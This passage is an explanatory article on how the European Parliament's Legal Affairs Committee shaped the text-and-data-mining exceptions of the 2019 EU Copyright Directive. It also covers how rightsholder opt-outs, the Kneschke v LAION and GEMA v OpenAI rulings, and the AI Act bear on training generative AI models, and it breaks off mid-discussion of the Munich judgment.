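# The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee and the text-and-data-mining exceptions in the 2019 Copyright Directive

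## How the Legal Affairs Committee shaped the exceptions, 2016 to 2019

Directive (EU) 2019/790 is the European Union's copyright law for the digital single market. Two of its articles cover text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works in order to mine them for scientific research. Article 4 allows anyone to copy works for mining, for any purpose, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Article 4 later became the disputed legal basis for training generative AI on copyrighted works in the EU.

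The European Commission's 2016 proposal contained nothing like Article 4. A general exception entered the draft in 2017 and returned in 2018 with an opt-out. It then became optional for national governments and finally mandatory. Most of this happened in or through the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI), which leads on copyright.

### Copying, exceptions and the EU's procedure

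The reproduction right in EU copyright law gives rightsholders the exclusive right to allow or forbid copying of a work, in whole or in part, even temporarily. A person can read a newspaper without copying it, but a computer that analyses thousands of newspapers nearly always makes copies. In the European Parliament's *Draft report on the proposal for a directive* (2017), Therese Comodini Cachia, a Maltese member of the Parliament, divided text and data mining into steps. The miner first gets access to the material, then copies it and "normalises" it, which means converting it into a format that software can process, or extracting it from a database. The software then analyses the material. Comodini Cachia regarded the analysis as reading, which needs no permission, and thought the copyright problem lay in the normalising.

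So a university could pay for a journal, let its staff read every article, and still infringe copyright by running a program over the same articles. The licence for the journal might also forbid mining outright. (Bare facts and data are a different matter: copyright does not protect them, and anyone may mine them.)

Anyone who mines protected works without the rightsholder's consent needs an exception, a rule that permits a particular use without that consent. Madiega (2018), in *Copyright in the digital single market*, a briefing for Parliament's research service, described how little the existing rules helped. A 2001 EU directive listed exceptions, but none dealt specifically with mining, and each country could choose which to adopt, apart from a mandatory one for temporary copies. The United Kingdom, then a member state, had an exception for mining, but a project allowed there might be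 an infringement in some other countries. Any new exception also had to satisfy the three-step test, which requires that it cover only special cases, not conflict with normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder.

The Commission drafts EU legislation. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then amend the draft and have to agree on a single text. Inside Parliament, a committee does the detailed work, and one of its members, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's report and negotiates its text. The full Parliament, or plenary, can confirm or refuse the committee's mandate to negotiate. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiate the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Because a directive takes effect through national laws, an exception that member states "shall" provide exists across the Union, while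 one they "may" provide exists only where a national legislature chooses to adopt it.

According to Research Professional News, JURI had already considered a mining exception in 2015. It approved an own-initiative report (a statement of position without legal force) by the German member Julia Reda, but only after removing her call for mandatory exceptions, including one for mining.

### From research organisations to anyone, and back

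The Commission presented its proposal on 14 September 2016. Article 3 required every member state to adopt an exception for research organisations that mined works for scientific research, provided they had lawful access, for example through a subscription or because the work was freely available online. Publishers could not override the exception by contract, and they got no compensation because the Commission expected the harm to be minimal. As Madiega summarised it, the exception covered only universities and research centres that were non-profit or had a public-interest mission. They could still use it when working in partnership with a company, but the company could not rely on it alone.

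Comodini Cachia, whom JURI had appointed rapporteur in October 2016, removed both limits in her draft of March 2017. Her Article 3 covered copies made by "a person who has lawful access to works and other subject-matter", on the sole condition that the copies were made for text and data mining. The paragraph no longer mentioned research organisations or scientific research. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, took this to mean mining by anyone for any purpose in its commentary *European Parliament legal affairs committee pushes for strong exception* (2017), and the wording supports that reading.

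Her draft had no opt-out either. It also kept the Commission's clause making contrary contract terms unenforceable, so a rightsholder who wanted to prevent mining would have had to control access to the work. The draft made two further proposals that went beyond copying. Publishers that sold mainly to researchers would have had to supply datasets to research organisations that had no subscription, charging no more than the cost of formatting. Each country would also have had to designate a secure store where others could check the data behind published research. The committee's later report included neither proposal.

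In June 2017 Axel Voss, a German member of the same centre-right group, the European People's Party (EPP), replaced her as rapporteur. The European Parliament's *Draft compromise amendments on Text and data mining* (2018), dated 24 May 2018, contain his first attempt at a deal on mining. Voss split the exception in two. Under point (a), member states would have had to let anyone, including companies, mine works "lawfully available online", unless the rightsholder had reserved such uses in a machine-readable format. Point (b) covered research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mined on a non-profit basis. It had no opt-out, and contracts could not override it. Voss gave press publishers their own way to opt out of point (a), which was to list their websites at a central online information point.

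This is very nearly the structure of the law that passed a year later, with one mandatory exception for research and another for everybody else, from which rightsholders could opt out. In *Can Voss salvage the text and data mining exception?*, COMMUNIA cautiously welcomed a binding exception for users outside research and thought the central list a good idea for all opt-outs, not only those of the press. It disliked the requirement in point (b) that researchers had "acquired" lawful access, because a court might read "acquired" as requiring a licence.

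The draft seems to have lasted twelve days. In *Axel Voss publishes compromise proposal for TDM provisions of Copyright Directive* (2018), the copyright research centre CREATe noted reports on Twitter that the wording had changed again on 5 June, "reversing course". These reports are weak evidence and do not show who persuaded Voss, but they are consistent with the text JURI voted on two weeks later.

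The Council probably influenced JURI's text. On 25 May, the day after Voss's draft, the national governments agreed their own position, which paired a mandatory research exception with an optional one for everyone else, Article 3a. Many delegations had asked for Article 3a (Council of the European Union, 2018). It covered only temporary copies, and some governments wanted to limit it further, to works that rightsholders had put online for free. Madiega described JURI's eventual text as in line with the Council's.

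### The votes, and the return of a mandatory exception

JURI voted on 20 June 2018. Its published report kept the mandatory Article 3 exception for research organisations and extended it to educational establishments and cultural heritage institutions that conduct research. Under a new Article 3a, member states "may provide" a further exception for lawfully accessible works, so long as rightsholders had not expressly reserved the use, "including by machine readable means". The word "temporary" does not appear in JURI's version of this exception, although Hogan Lovells' *DSM Watch* (2018), a law firm's account of the vote, described it as one for temporary copies, as the Council's version was. The committee also loosened the definition of mining to cover generating information "including, but not limited to" patterns, trends and correlations.

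The report passed by 14 votes to 9, with 2 abstentions. Seven of the votes in favour came from the EPP. The Socialists split, with two for and four against, and all three Greens, including Reda, voted against. Members were voting on the whole directive, so the count is weak evidence of their views on text and data mining.

On 5 July the plenary refused to let JURI open negotiations, by 318 votes to 278 with 31 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Modernisation of European copyright rules*, an online history of the file. The text therefore went back to the plenary for amendment. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a note on the proceedings, lists 86 amendments from JURI and 166 from other members and groups. On 12 September Parliament approved a revised position by 438 votes to 226, with 39 abstentions.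 This position kept Article 3 and the optional Article 3a, which covered mining, the same in substance as in the committee's report.

Comodini Cachia influenced that position too. A new recital (one of the numbered reasons at the front of an EU law) repeats her explanation of how mining works almost word for word, including its distinction between normalising and reading. The position does not include her exception for any person with lawful access.

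Trilogues began on 2 October 2018, and four more meetings followed by 13 December (Council of the European Union, 2019). The negotiators reached a deal at about nine in the evening on 13 February 2019, after three days and about twenty hours of talks. Agence Europe's *Last-minute agreement on the copyright reform* noted in a single sentence that the exception for text and data mining was mandatory. The wording had changed from "may" to "shall" during the closed meetings. Neither Parliament nor the Council had asked for this in its opening position, and it is hard to trace who asked for it during the negotiations.

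The final deal kept the opt-out. CREATe's *Agreement reached at final trilogue negotiation* explained that where rightsholders use it, only research organisations can still mine. JURI approved the deal on 25 February by 16 votes to 9, according to CREATe's *JURI approves copyright reform text* (2019). Parliament approved it in March and the Council in April, and Article 3a became Article 4.

| Version | Who benefits | Mandatory for member states? | Opt-out for rightsholders? |
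|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, September 2016 | Research organisations | Yes | No |
| Comodini Cachia's draft, March 2017 | Anyone with lawful access | Yes | No |
| Voss's compromise, 24 May 2018, point (a) | Anyone, for works lawfully available online | Yes | Yes |
| Voss's compromise, 24 May 2018, point (b) | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, not for profit | Yes | No |
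| Council position, 25 May 2018, Article 3a | Anyone, for temporary copies | No | Yes |
| JURI report (June 2018) and Parliament position (September 2018), Article 3 | Research organisations; educational and heritage institutions that do research | Yes | No |
| JURI report and Parliament position, Article 3a | Anyone | No | Yes |
| Final directive, 2019, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Yes | No |
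| Final directive, 2019, Article 4 | Anyone | Yes | Yes |

### What researchers, libraries, publishers and technology firms wanted

The researchers' slogan, "the right to read is the right to mine", was a fair summary of their position. In *Once upon a time there was a pirate fighting for the reform*, its comment on the Reda report, the League of European Research Universities (LERU) asked for a mandatory exception that private contracts could not override and that covered commercial as well as non-commercial purposes. Maria Elisabeth Rehbinder, a lawyer for a Finnish university, told JURI much the same at a hearing on 22 March 2017. *Mining Is The New Reading* (Ermert, 2017) reported her complaint that publishers used "unfair contracts" to stop people from mining content they had already paid for.

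Many academics wanted a broad exception. Reto Hilty and Heiko Richter of the Max Planck Institute proposed that everyone be allowed to mine content they could lawfully access, and that research organisations also be able to mine content they could not otherwise reach. Two studies for Parliament's policy department also warned against too narrow an exception or argued for a wider one. JURI settled on an optional general exception, against the advice Parliament had commissioned.

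Publishers at the hearing saw no evidence that anyone needed further mandatory exceptions. Carlo Lavizzari, counsel for the trade association of scientific, technical and medical publishers, said that researchers paid nothing extra to mine and pointed to initiatives already under way in individual countries. He suggested that the real demand for more exceptions came from American technology companies, saying of those pushing for them, "They sit in Palo Alto."

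Libraries liked the research exception but saw little value in the optional one. In *Briefing on the JURI compromise on the Copyright Directive* (2018), IFLA, the international library federation, called an exception that was optional and could be overridden "the equivalent of having nothing in place". It feared that governments would adopt the weak Article 3a instead of the better exceptions they could already create under the 2001 directive. After the September vote, IFLA added in *The European Parliament's position on the Digital Single Market Directive* (2018) that a plain "all rights reserved" notice would be enough to block mining. It also objected to a clause that barred users from combining exceptions, which would have prevented a library from mining a copy it had made to preserve a fragile recording.

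The technology industry objected that an optional exception would fragment the law, with different rules in each country. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE said in *European Parliament takes step backwards on Copyright in the Digital Single Market* (2018), a statement issued on the day of JURI's vote, that the committee had missed its chance.

The trilogue negotiators met that objection and let publishers block mining outside research. Several research groups accepted the compromise. CREATe reported that the European Alliance for Research Excellence, which had lobbied for a broad mandatory exception for everyone with lawful access, welcomed the result despite the opt-out. LIBER, the association of European research libraries, judged that the research exception came "fairly close" to its slogan.

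### Why other articles took the attention

Few people outside these circles followed any of this, although Hogan Lovells counted text and data mining among the three most closely scrutinised parts of the directive. People marched about the other two, Article 11 and Article 13 (Articles 15 and 17 in the final law).

Article 11 gave press publishers a new right to demand payment for online uses of their publications, which opponents called a "link tax". Google had closed the Spanish edition of Google News after Spain introduced a similar compulsory fee for news aggregators in 2014. Article 13 made platforms such as YouTube responsible for what their users uploaded, and critics expected platforms to respond with automatic filters that could not tell a parody from a pirated copy. More than 160 scholars signed a petition against the committee's text, and over 70 academics and internet experts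 wrote a letter about Article 13. The United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of expression also raised concerns. JURI approved Article 11 by 13 votes to 12 and Article 13 by 15 to 10.

Both articles moved money between large industries and affected things that ordinary people did online every day, while text and data mining did neither in any obvious way in 2018. There was also less to dispute, because Parliament and the Council held almost the same position on mining from June onwards. The Council of the European Union (2018) did not list it among the major open issues for the trilogue of 13 December. The switch from an optional to a mandatory exception got very little public debate, although it has turned out to be one of the most consequential changes in the directive.

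### What legislators and lobbyists said about artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence came up in the debate mostly as a reason to widen the exception. In March 2018 a large group of university and research bodies and some companies warned JURI that excluding private firms from the exception would harm AI research in Europe. DIGITALEUROPE called mining "fundamental for innovation, growth and research in Artificial Intelligence". The day after the trilogue deal, LIBER (2019) welcomed exceptions for a technique that it said "forms the basis of Artificial Intelligence". When Parliament approved the law in March 2019, the software industry group BSA said the mandatory exception opened the way to AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves copyright reform*.

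The clearest official evidence that lawmakers had AI in mind is Parliament's online history of the file, which says the two legislators added the mandatory general exception "to contribute to the development of data analytics and artificial intelligence". But Madiega wrote this account for the research service after the directive had appeared in the Official Journal in May 2019, and no member voted on it. Members did vote on Parliament's position of September 2018, which gives a more modest reason for Article 3a, "to encourage innovation also in the private sector". The Council, in Madiega's summary, reasoned that public bodies and companies already mined data to provide government services, take complex business decisions and develop new applications or technologies.

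These statements describe analysis, in which a miner studies many works and learns something about them, or builds a tool with what it has learned. Nobody in them discussed a model that writes articles, draws pictures or composes music, perhaps in competition with the people whose works were used to train it. They didn't exclude such a model either, since "new applications or technologies" and "artificial intelligence" are both broad phrases. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, three and a half years after the directive's publication. The record supports the claim that legislators meant Article 4 to help AI developers, but it is much weaker evidence that they had considered how developers would use the permission for generative models.

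## What Articles 3 and 4 allow, and how a rightsholder opts out

The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), kept JURI's open-ended definition of mining, which covers "any automated analytical technique". Whether mining is allowed depends on who does it, how they got access to the work and, under Article 4, whether the rightsholder has opted out.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
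|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Rights it limits | Copying of works and press publications, extraction from databases | The same, plus copying and adapting computer programs |
| Access to the work | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| How long the miner may keep copies | As long as the research needs them, including to verify results, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them |
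| Can the rightsholder opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid the mining? | No | Yes |

Both articles permit only copying and extraction. A miner who wants to publish the copies or pass them to someone else needs another exception or a licence. Article 3 doesn't cover computer programs, so a university that wants to mine software code has to use Article 4 and respect any opt-out.

### The conditions in detail

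Under Article 2(1), a research organisation can be a university or any other entity whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. Recital 12 gives research institutes and hospitals as examples. The entity must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in its research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises.

A research organisation's links with a company disqualify it from Article 3 only if the company has decisive influence over it, for instance as a shareholder, and could get preferential access to its results. A laboratory is still covered if a firm only pays for its computers. Under recital 11, researchers may have a private partner do the mining for them with its own tools.

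Lawful access is fairly easy to establish, because under recitals 14 and 18 it covers anything freely available online. The recitals do not address works that someone else has put online illegally. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar addressed these in November 2026, in a non-binding opinion to the Court of Justice on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to *EuGH-Gutachten*, a German summary of the opinion by Cornelißen (2026), his view is that developers may not harvest obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or circumvent technical protection. The word "obviously" seems to leave open whether they may use a picture that a blogger has reposted without permission, which is a more common case.

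For a paying customer, the biggest difference between the two articles is that a contract can rule out mining under Article 4 but not under Article 3. Article 7(1) kept the Commission's proposed ban on contract terms that contradict Article 3. It does not mention Article 4, and recital 18 accepts a contract as one way of reserving rights in works that are not publicly online. Publishers may still protect their servers against heavy downloading by researchers, for example by checking users' identities, but only as far as security requires. Miners may not break a technical lock themselves. If a rightsholder offers no way past it, recital 7 leaves it to the member state to act.

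Recital 17 keeps the Commission's reason for denying rightsholders compensation, which is that an exception limited to scientific research would do them little harm. But the recital denies compensation under the "exceptions", in the plural, which appears to include Article 4. The Commission's reason doesn't fit Article 4, because that exception is open to any company.

### One photograph, three users

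Suppose a photographer posts a picture on a freely accessible website that carries a valid opt-out. A university laboratory studying how shop signs have changed may still copy the picture under Article 3, because neither the opt-out nor a ban on scraping in the website's terms binds the laboratory. The laboratory may keep the copy so that others can check its findings, but Article 3 does not allow it to put the picture in a public archive.

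A company building a commercial image-recognition product can rely only on Article 4. Because the photographer has opted out, that exception does not cover the picture, and the company needs a licence. If the photographer had not opted out, the company could have copied the picture without paying and kept it for as long as the mining required. Working with the laboratory would not help the company much, because it could not use the laboratory's exception for its own product, although the laboratory could use the company's software for its own research.

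The third user is a non-profit association that copies the picture while building a dataset. It gives the dataset away, and companies then train commercial models on it. Building a dataset may not count as research, and the companies' later use may matter. German courts have ruled on almost exactly these facts.

### *Kneschke v LAION*

In the second half of 2021, LAION, a German non-profit association, built LAION-5B, a table of 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a link to an online image with a text description. It started from an existing list of web addresses and descriptions, downloaded the images, and used software to check whether each image matched its description. It discarded the poor matches and recorded the links and descriptions of the rest.

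One of the images LAION downloaded was a watermarked preview of a picture by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke, from the website of an agency that marketed his work. The agency's terms of use had barred automated programs from accessing the site, including for scraping and indexing, since at least January 2021. Kneschke asked the Regional Court of Hamburg to forbid LAION from copying the picture.

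The court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024. It first rejected LAION's argument that an older exception for temporary copies covered the download. LAION had deliberately downloaded the image to analyse it, and had itself programmed any automatic deletion.

The court decided the case under the research exception, Section 60d of the German Copyright Act. It held that scientific research includes preparatory work aimed at later knowledge, so compiling a dataset can qualify before anyone has learned anything from it. It found LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION published the dataset free of charge, even though companies might use it too. Kneschke also argued that a company had financed the dataset and placed its own employees in important positions at LAION. He had to show that the company had both decisive influence over LAION and preferential access to the results, and the court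 found his account insufficient.

Kneschke appealed, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) ruled against him on 10 December 2025. According to the court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the judges agreed that LAION had done research, which they classed as applied, and that commercial use of the dataset made no difference because no private company had decisive influence over LAION.

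The judges also held that LAION could rely on the general exception, Germany's version of Article 4, a point the lower court had left open. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, they regarded matching pictures to descriptions as automated analysis in its own right, so it did not matter that the matching came before any training.

A non-profit can apparently copy billions of images for research, including those whose owners have opted out, and share the resulting list with anyone. Companies benefit less. LAION-5B contains links, so a company that wants the images has to download them itself. It needs its own legal basis for doing so, normally Article 4, and an opt-out can remove that basis.

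The case also does not settle whether training itself is lawful. In *LAION Round 2* (2025), Paul Keller of the digital-policy organisation Open Future pointed out that LAION made the disputed copies so that an already trained model could check the descriptions.

heise's *AI Training* reported that the appeal court allowed a further appeal because no top court had yet ruled on copyright and AI training. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case on 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026). Its judgment, which could overturn the Hamburg rulings, is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

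### Whether ordinary language is machine-readable

The two Hamburg courts disagreed about the agency's terms of use. Under Article 4(3), a rightsholder must reserve the use "expressly" and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is publicly available online. Recital 18 is stricter, because it treats machine-readable means as the only appropriate ones for such content. Yet it gives "terms and conditions of a website" as an example of machine-readable means, although these are written in ordinary sentences for people to read.

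Both courts accepted that Kneschke could rely on a reservation made by his agency. The Regional Court was also inclined to accept the reservation's wording, though it did not have to decide the point, because it reasoned that current AI systems can interpret a sentence that forbids scraping. It found it contradictory to let developers use the exception to build ever better text-reading models without requiring them to use such models to read opt-outs. Kneschke had not shown that suitable technology existed in 2021, but the Regional Court suspected that LAION had it, since LAION's software had to process the image descriptions.

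In Keller's account, the appeal court applied a stricter test, under which a machine must be able to interpret the reservation well enough for an automated process to leave the work alone. The judges found that software available in 2021 could not do this with the agency's sentence. The sentence also did not mention text and data mining, so a machine would have had to work out that a ban on bots and scraping covered mining.

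The courts' reasoning was closer than their results. Both judged the opt-out by the technology available when LAION copied the picture, and they differed mainly over what software could do in 2021. Keller doubted that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025, after large language models had become widely available. That seems right, and it means the same sentence on a website may have had no legal effect in 2021 but be a valid opt-out today, though nobody can say exactly when it became valid.

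Courts elsewhere have not settled the matter. Keller described a Dutch and a Danish ruling, neither about AI training. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that Article 4(3) does not require a single technical standard, but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process the reservation. In October 2025 Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court accepted a company's ban on scraping or data mining, published in an ordinary web-page policy. Under the Danish approach, almost any clear notice on a public page would be enough.

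Szpunar's view lies between these positions. Cornelißen reported that he considered robots.txt, a file that websites use to instruct crawlers, a suitable way to opt out, along with Google-Extended, Google's control for AI uses. A reservation in a website's terms could also suffice if current crawlers reliably understand it. Szpunar thought uniform standards would be ideal and believed they were coming.

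This is the most authoritative guidance so far, but its authority is weak. Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because they were hypothetical in this dispute (Court of Justice of the EU, press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warned that he would sometimes give only a provisional view on hypothetical matters. The judges may therefore decide the case without addressing opt-outs. They had set no date for their judgment when he delivered the opinion.

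### Robots.txt and its rivals

Most opt-outs use robots.txt, a short text file on a website that lists which crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) may visit which pages. The file cannot block a crawler that ignores these instructions. The website owner usually has to name each unwanted crawler and update the list as new ones appear.

A robots.txt file also applies only to the website it sits on. A photographer can block every AI crawler from her own site, but if a newspaper licenses the picture or a fan reposts it, that site's robots.txt file governs the copy, and she usually has no say over it. Kneschke was in a similar position, because LAION took his picture from a website the agency controlled.

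The Directive does not clearly resolve whether a reservation made on one website covers copies of the work on others. Article 4(3) concerns works that their rightsholders have reserved, which suggests that a reservation should apply to the work on every site. The Hamburg appeal court's test suggests the opposite, since a crawler can hardly act on a notice that exists only on a website it never visited. Rightsholders could put the reservation in the image file itself. Keller mentioned two schemes that can carry opt-outs, C2PA and IPTC PLUS, which both use information attached to media files. But a website that strips this information from uploaded pictures will also remove the opt-out.

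Several other systems compete with these. In September 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, launched an extension of robots.txt with separate settings for search, AI training and the use of content as input to AI answers. In December 2025 a group supported mainly by American online publishers released Really Simple Licensing, which also lets rightsholders state a price. Two more protocols, TDMRep and TDM·AI, are specifically for Article 4 opt-outs.

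Keller thought the opt-out systems needed a common vocabulary before any crawler could obey them reliably. He is an editor of one attempt to write that vocabulary at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. He also feared that without open standards, opt-outs would support new middlemen who charge for each visit to the open web.

### What the AI Act adds

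Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 separately requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how the provider identifies and respects opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The Regional Court of Hamburg relied on this phrase when it suggested that developers should use AI to read opt-outs written in ordinary language.

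A voluntary Code of Practice spells out the duty in more detail. Companies that sign it promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and respect other suitable machine-readable protocols. Cooper (2026) wrote in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed.

The scope of the promise depends on what counts as "other suitable protocols". In December 2025 the European Commission was consulting on a list of generally agreed protocols that model providers would have to follow. It has also been studying whether a central registry of opt-outs would be feasible. Voss's draft of May 2018 contained a smaller version of this idea, an online information point where press publishers could list their websites. A registry could help with copies hosted elsewhere, but only if crawlers could recognise a registered work wherever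 they found it, which is much harder than reading a text file.

A rightsholder also has to find out whether a developer respected the opt-out. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar's answer was that the AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. Such a summary may show that a developer used a particular website, but a photographer is unlikely to learn from it whether one picture was among the billions used.

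### The training signal of October 2026

At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to support a new opt-out signal for AI training by 2027. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal. A website owner would add a few lines to an existing robots.txt file to refuse AI training by every crawler at once. Owners would no longer have to name crawlers one by one, which Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, called the proposal's key value. A machine could also act on this signal far more easily than on the sentence in Kneschke's case.

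Cooper had two main reservations about the proposal, the first concerning its status. Kelley submitted it to the IETF as an individual draft, which anyone can do, and the IETF receives more than 1,000 of these each year. The IETF's own working group on AI preferences had two other drafts further along, one of which already contained a similar mechanism. With the four largest search and AI providers behind it, Kelley's version could become the standard in practice whatever the working group decides.

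Her second objection was that the signal has no matching setting for search, although Google and Microsoft account for almost the entire web search market and the working group had provisionally agreed on a definition of search. A publisher therefore cannot use the signal to declare, in one simple statement, that it allows search but not training.

The signal also does not cover retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot answers a query by fetching web pages at that moment. Cooper wrote that the industry had already shifted its attention from training to uses of this kind, and the working group was still arguing about how to define them. Because the signal sits in a website's robots.txt file, it does not help a photographer whose picture appears on someone else's site.

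## Whether training a generative AI model counts as text and data mining

An opt-out matters only if Article 4 covers training. If it does, a developer may train on any work it can lawfully access until the rightsholder objects. Otherwise, the developer needs a licence or another exception for every protected work it copies, even if the rightsholder has not opted out through a tool such as robots.txt.

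### The argument that it does

The case for coverage has four premises:

1. Training a model involves copying works, so the developer needs an exception or a licence.
2. The developer makes these copies for automated analysis that yields patterns and correlations, which is how Article 2(2) defines mining.
3. Nothing in the purpose of Article 4 excludes generative models.
4. The three-step test does not exclude them either.

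It follows that training is lawful if the developer had lawful access and no valid opt-out applied.

The first premise is easy to support. The Regional Court of Munich described how training works in its judgment in *GEMA v OpenAI*, published as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). A developer collects text, converts it into machine-readable form where necessary, splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a number. Training then adjusts the model's parameters until they capture how the tokens relate to one another. Collecting and converting the text plainly makes copies. Rightsholders have good reason to agree, because without copying they would have no claim against training. A developer who could show that training copied nothing would not need Article 4.

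For the second premise, supporters point to the breadth of the definition. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, argued that it covers both collecting lawfully accessible data for a training corpus and copying the data while developing an algorithm that estimates probabilities. Such an algorithm reasonably describes a language model, which learns what words tend to follow others.

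### Whether training takes expression as well as information

Critics reply that mining was meant to extract information, which copyright has never protected. They argue that a developer trains on a novel to make the model write good prose, not to learn the plot, and therefore needs the author's choice and arrangement of words, which copyright does protect.

This is true of what training uses, but it is a weak argument about Article 2(2), because the definition does not require the miner to ignore how a text is written. A linguist who runs software over ten thousand novels to see how sentences have grown shorter is also analysing expression, and hardly anyone would deny that she is mining. She comes away with a set of facts about the novels, and supporters see a trained model as a very large set of such facts.

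The objection is stronger against later stages of training. The Munich judgment describes a further phase in which the developer adjusts the model using selected prompts and ideal answers. A developer that used someone's protected articles as the ideal answers would be teaching the model to produce similar text, which would be hard to call "analysis".

### Whether it matters what legislators foresaw in 2019

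Nicola Lucchi made the best-known version of this objection in *Generative AI and Copyright: Training, Creation, Regulation*, a study that JURI commissioned and Parliament published in July 2025. Lucchi argued that the mining exceptions do not match the way developers train generative models, and that the EU had not designed the exceptions for such expressive uses. Robert Kneschke had also argued in his case against LAION that legislators did not have AI training in mind.

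Legislators probably did not foresee generative AI, since the record from 2016 to 2019 contains much about AI in general but nothing about models that write or draw. But a law can apply to a technology that legislators did not foresee, and rightsholders rely on this principle themselves. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich court applied the 2001 reproduction right to the parameters of a language model on the ground that the right is technologically neutral. It would be odd to read the right so broadly and limit the exception to the technology of 2019, although courts traditionally read exceptions more narrowly than rights.

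The AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs also counts against the objection, since the duty would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with building AI models. A critic can answer that the duty might concern only the collection of data, and that a 2024 law cannot change what legislators meant in 2019. The duty is still good evidence of how the EU's legislators understood Article 4 in 2024.

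### Whether the three-step test rules it out

Article 7(2) of the Directive applies the three-step test to both mining exceptions. Even if training counts as mining, a court might refuse to apply Article 4 if it finds that training conflicts with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably prejudices their owners.

In *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben called the three-step test a "backdoor" for declaring the exceptions inapplicable and argued against using it that way. Eleonora Rosati replied in IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025) that there was no backdoor, because international law already requires every exception to pass the test. In her view, the exceptions also have their own limits and do not cover all unlicensed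 AI development.

Most of the argument concerns the second step, normal exploitation. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*, also on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, borrowed an idea from the American fair use debate, that machine-made works can flood a market and reduce sales of the originals even when no output copies any of them. The post argued that the second step was always about this kind of economic competition.

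Advocate General Szpunar took a different view in his opinion of November 2026. According to *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), he reasoned that copyright does not protect against competition as such. An image generator may well take commissions away from a photographer without reproducing any of her pictures. But so may a rival photographer who has studied her work closely, and copyright does not stop him. The developer made copies and the rival perhaps did not, but customers are not buying those copies.

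Lost licence fees are a better ground for the objection than competition from outputs. According to Schrepel, Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. If selling these licences is now a normal way to exploit a work, an exception that lets developers train for free seems to conflict with that exploitation. But the same reasoning would rule out most exceptions, because an owner could in principle sell a licence for almost any use. Szpunar also thought that licensing works individually would involve considerable transaction costs.

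Supporters add that Article 4 lets a rightsholder opt out and then sell a licence, so the exception cannot conflict with normal exploitation. The market-dilution post called this a fallacy, citing the technical burden on individual authors and the works already in training sets. The second point is hard to answer, because opting out today does not remove a novel from a model trained three years ago.

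How much training harms rightsholders is partly an empirical question, and there is little evidence. According to the guest post on IPKat, a court should apply the test case by case, with economic evidence of prejudice, instead of drawing general conclusions. The opinion does not provide that evidence. Schrepel found that 34 of its 239 points make some claim about the market, that 18 of those cite no source, and that only one cites a figure, which Google disputes. He added that the lack of a source does not make a claim wrong and that several of the claims are standard.

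### Memorisation and *GEMA v OpenAI*

A trained model has memorised training material if it retains the material in a form that it can reproduce in an output. This is a problem for developers who rely on Article 4, because memorised material, such as a song, stays in the model after the analysis ends.

GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, among them Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", or requested a song's chorus or first verse. It replied with altered but clearly recognisable versions, without searching the web.

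The Munich court found largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It held that the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance. It also rejected OpenAI's claim that GEMA had provoked the outputs. To show how easily a user can steer a chatbot, OpenAI had written a riddle with thirteen parts (another word for "without breath", six times six as a number, and so on) whose answers together made up lines from two of the songs. The judges thought GEMA's plain questions had done little to steer the chatbot compared with the riddle.

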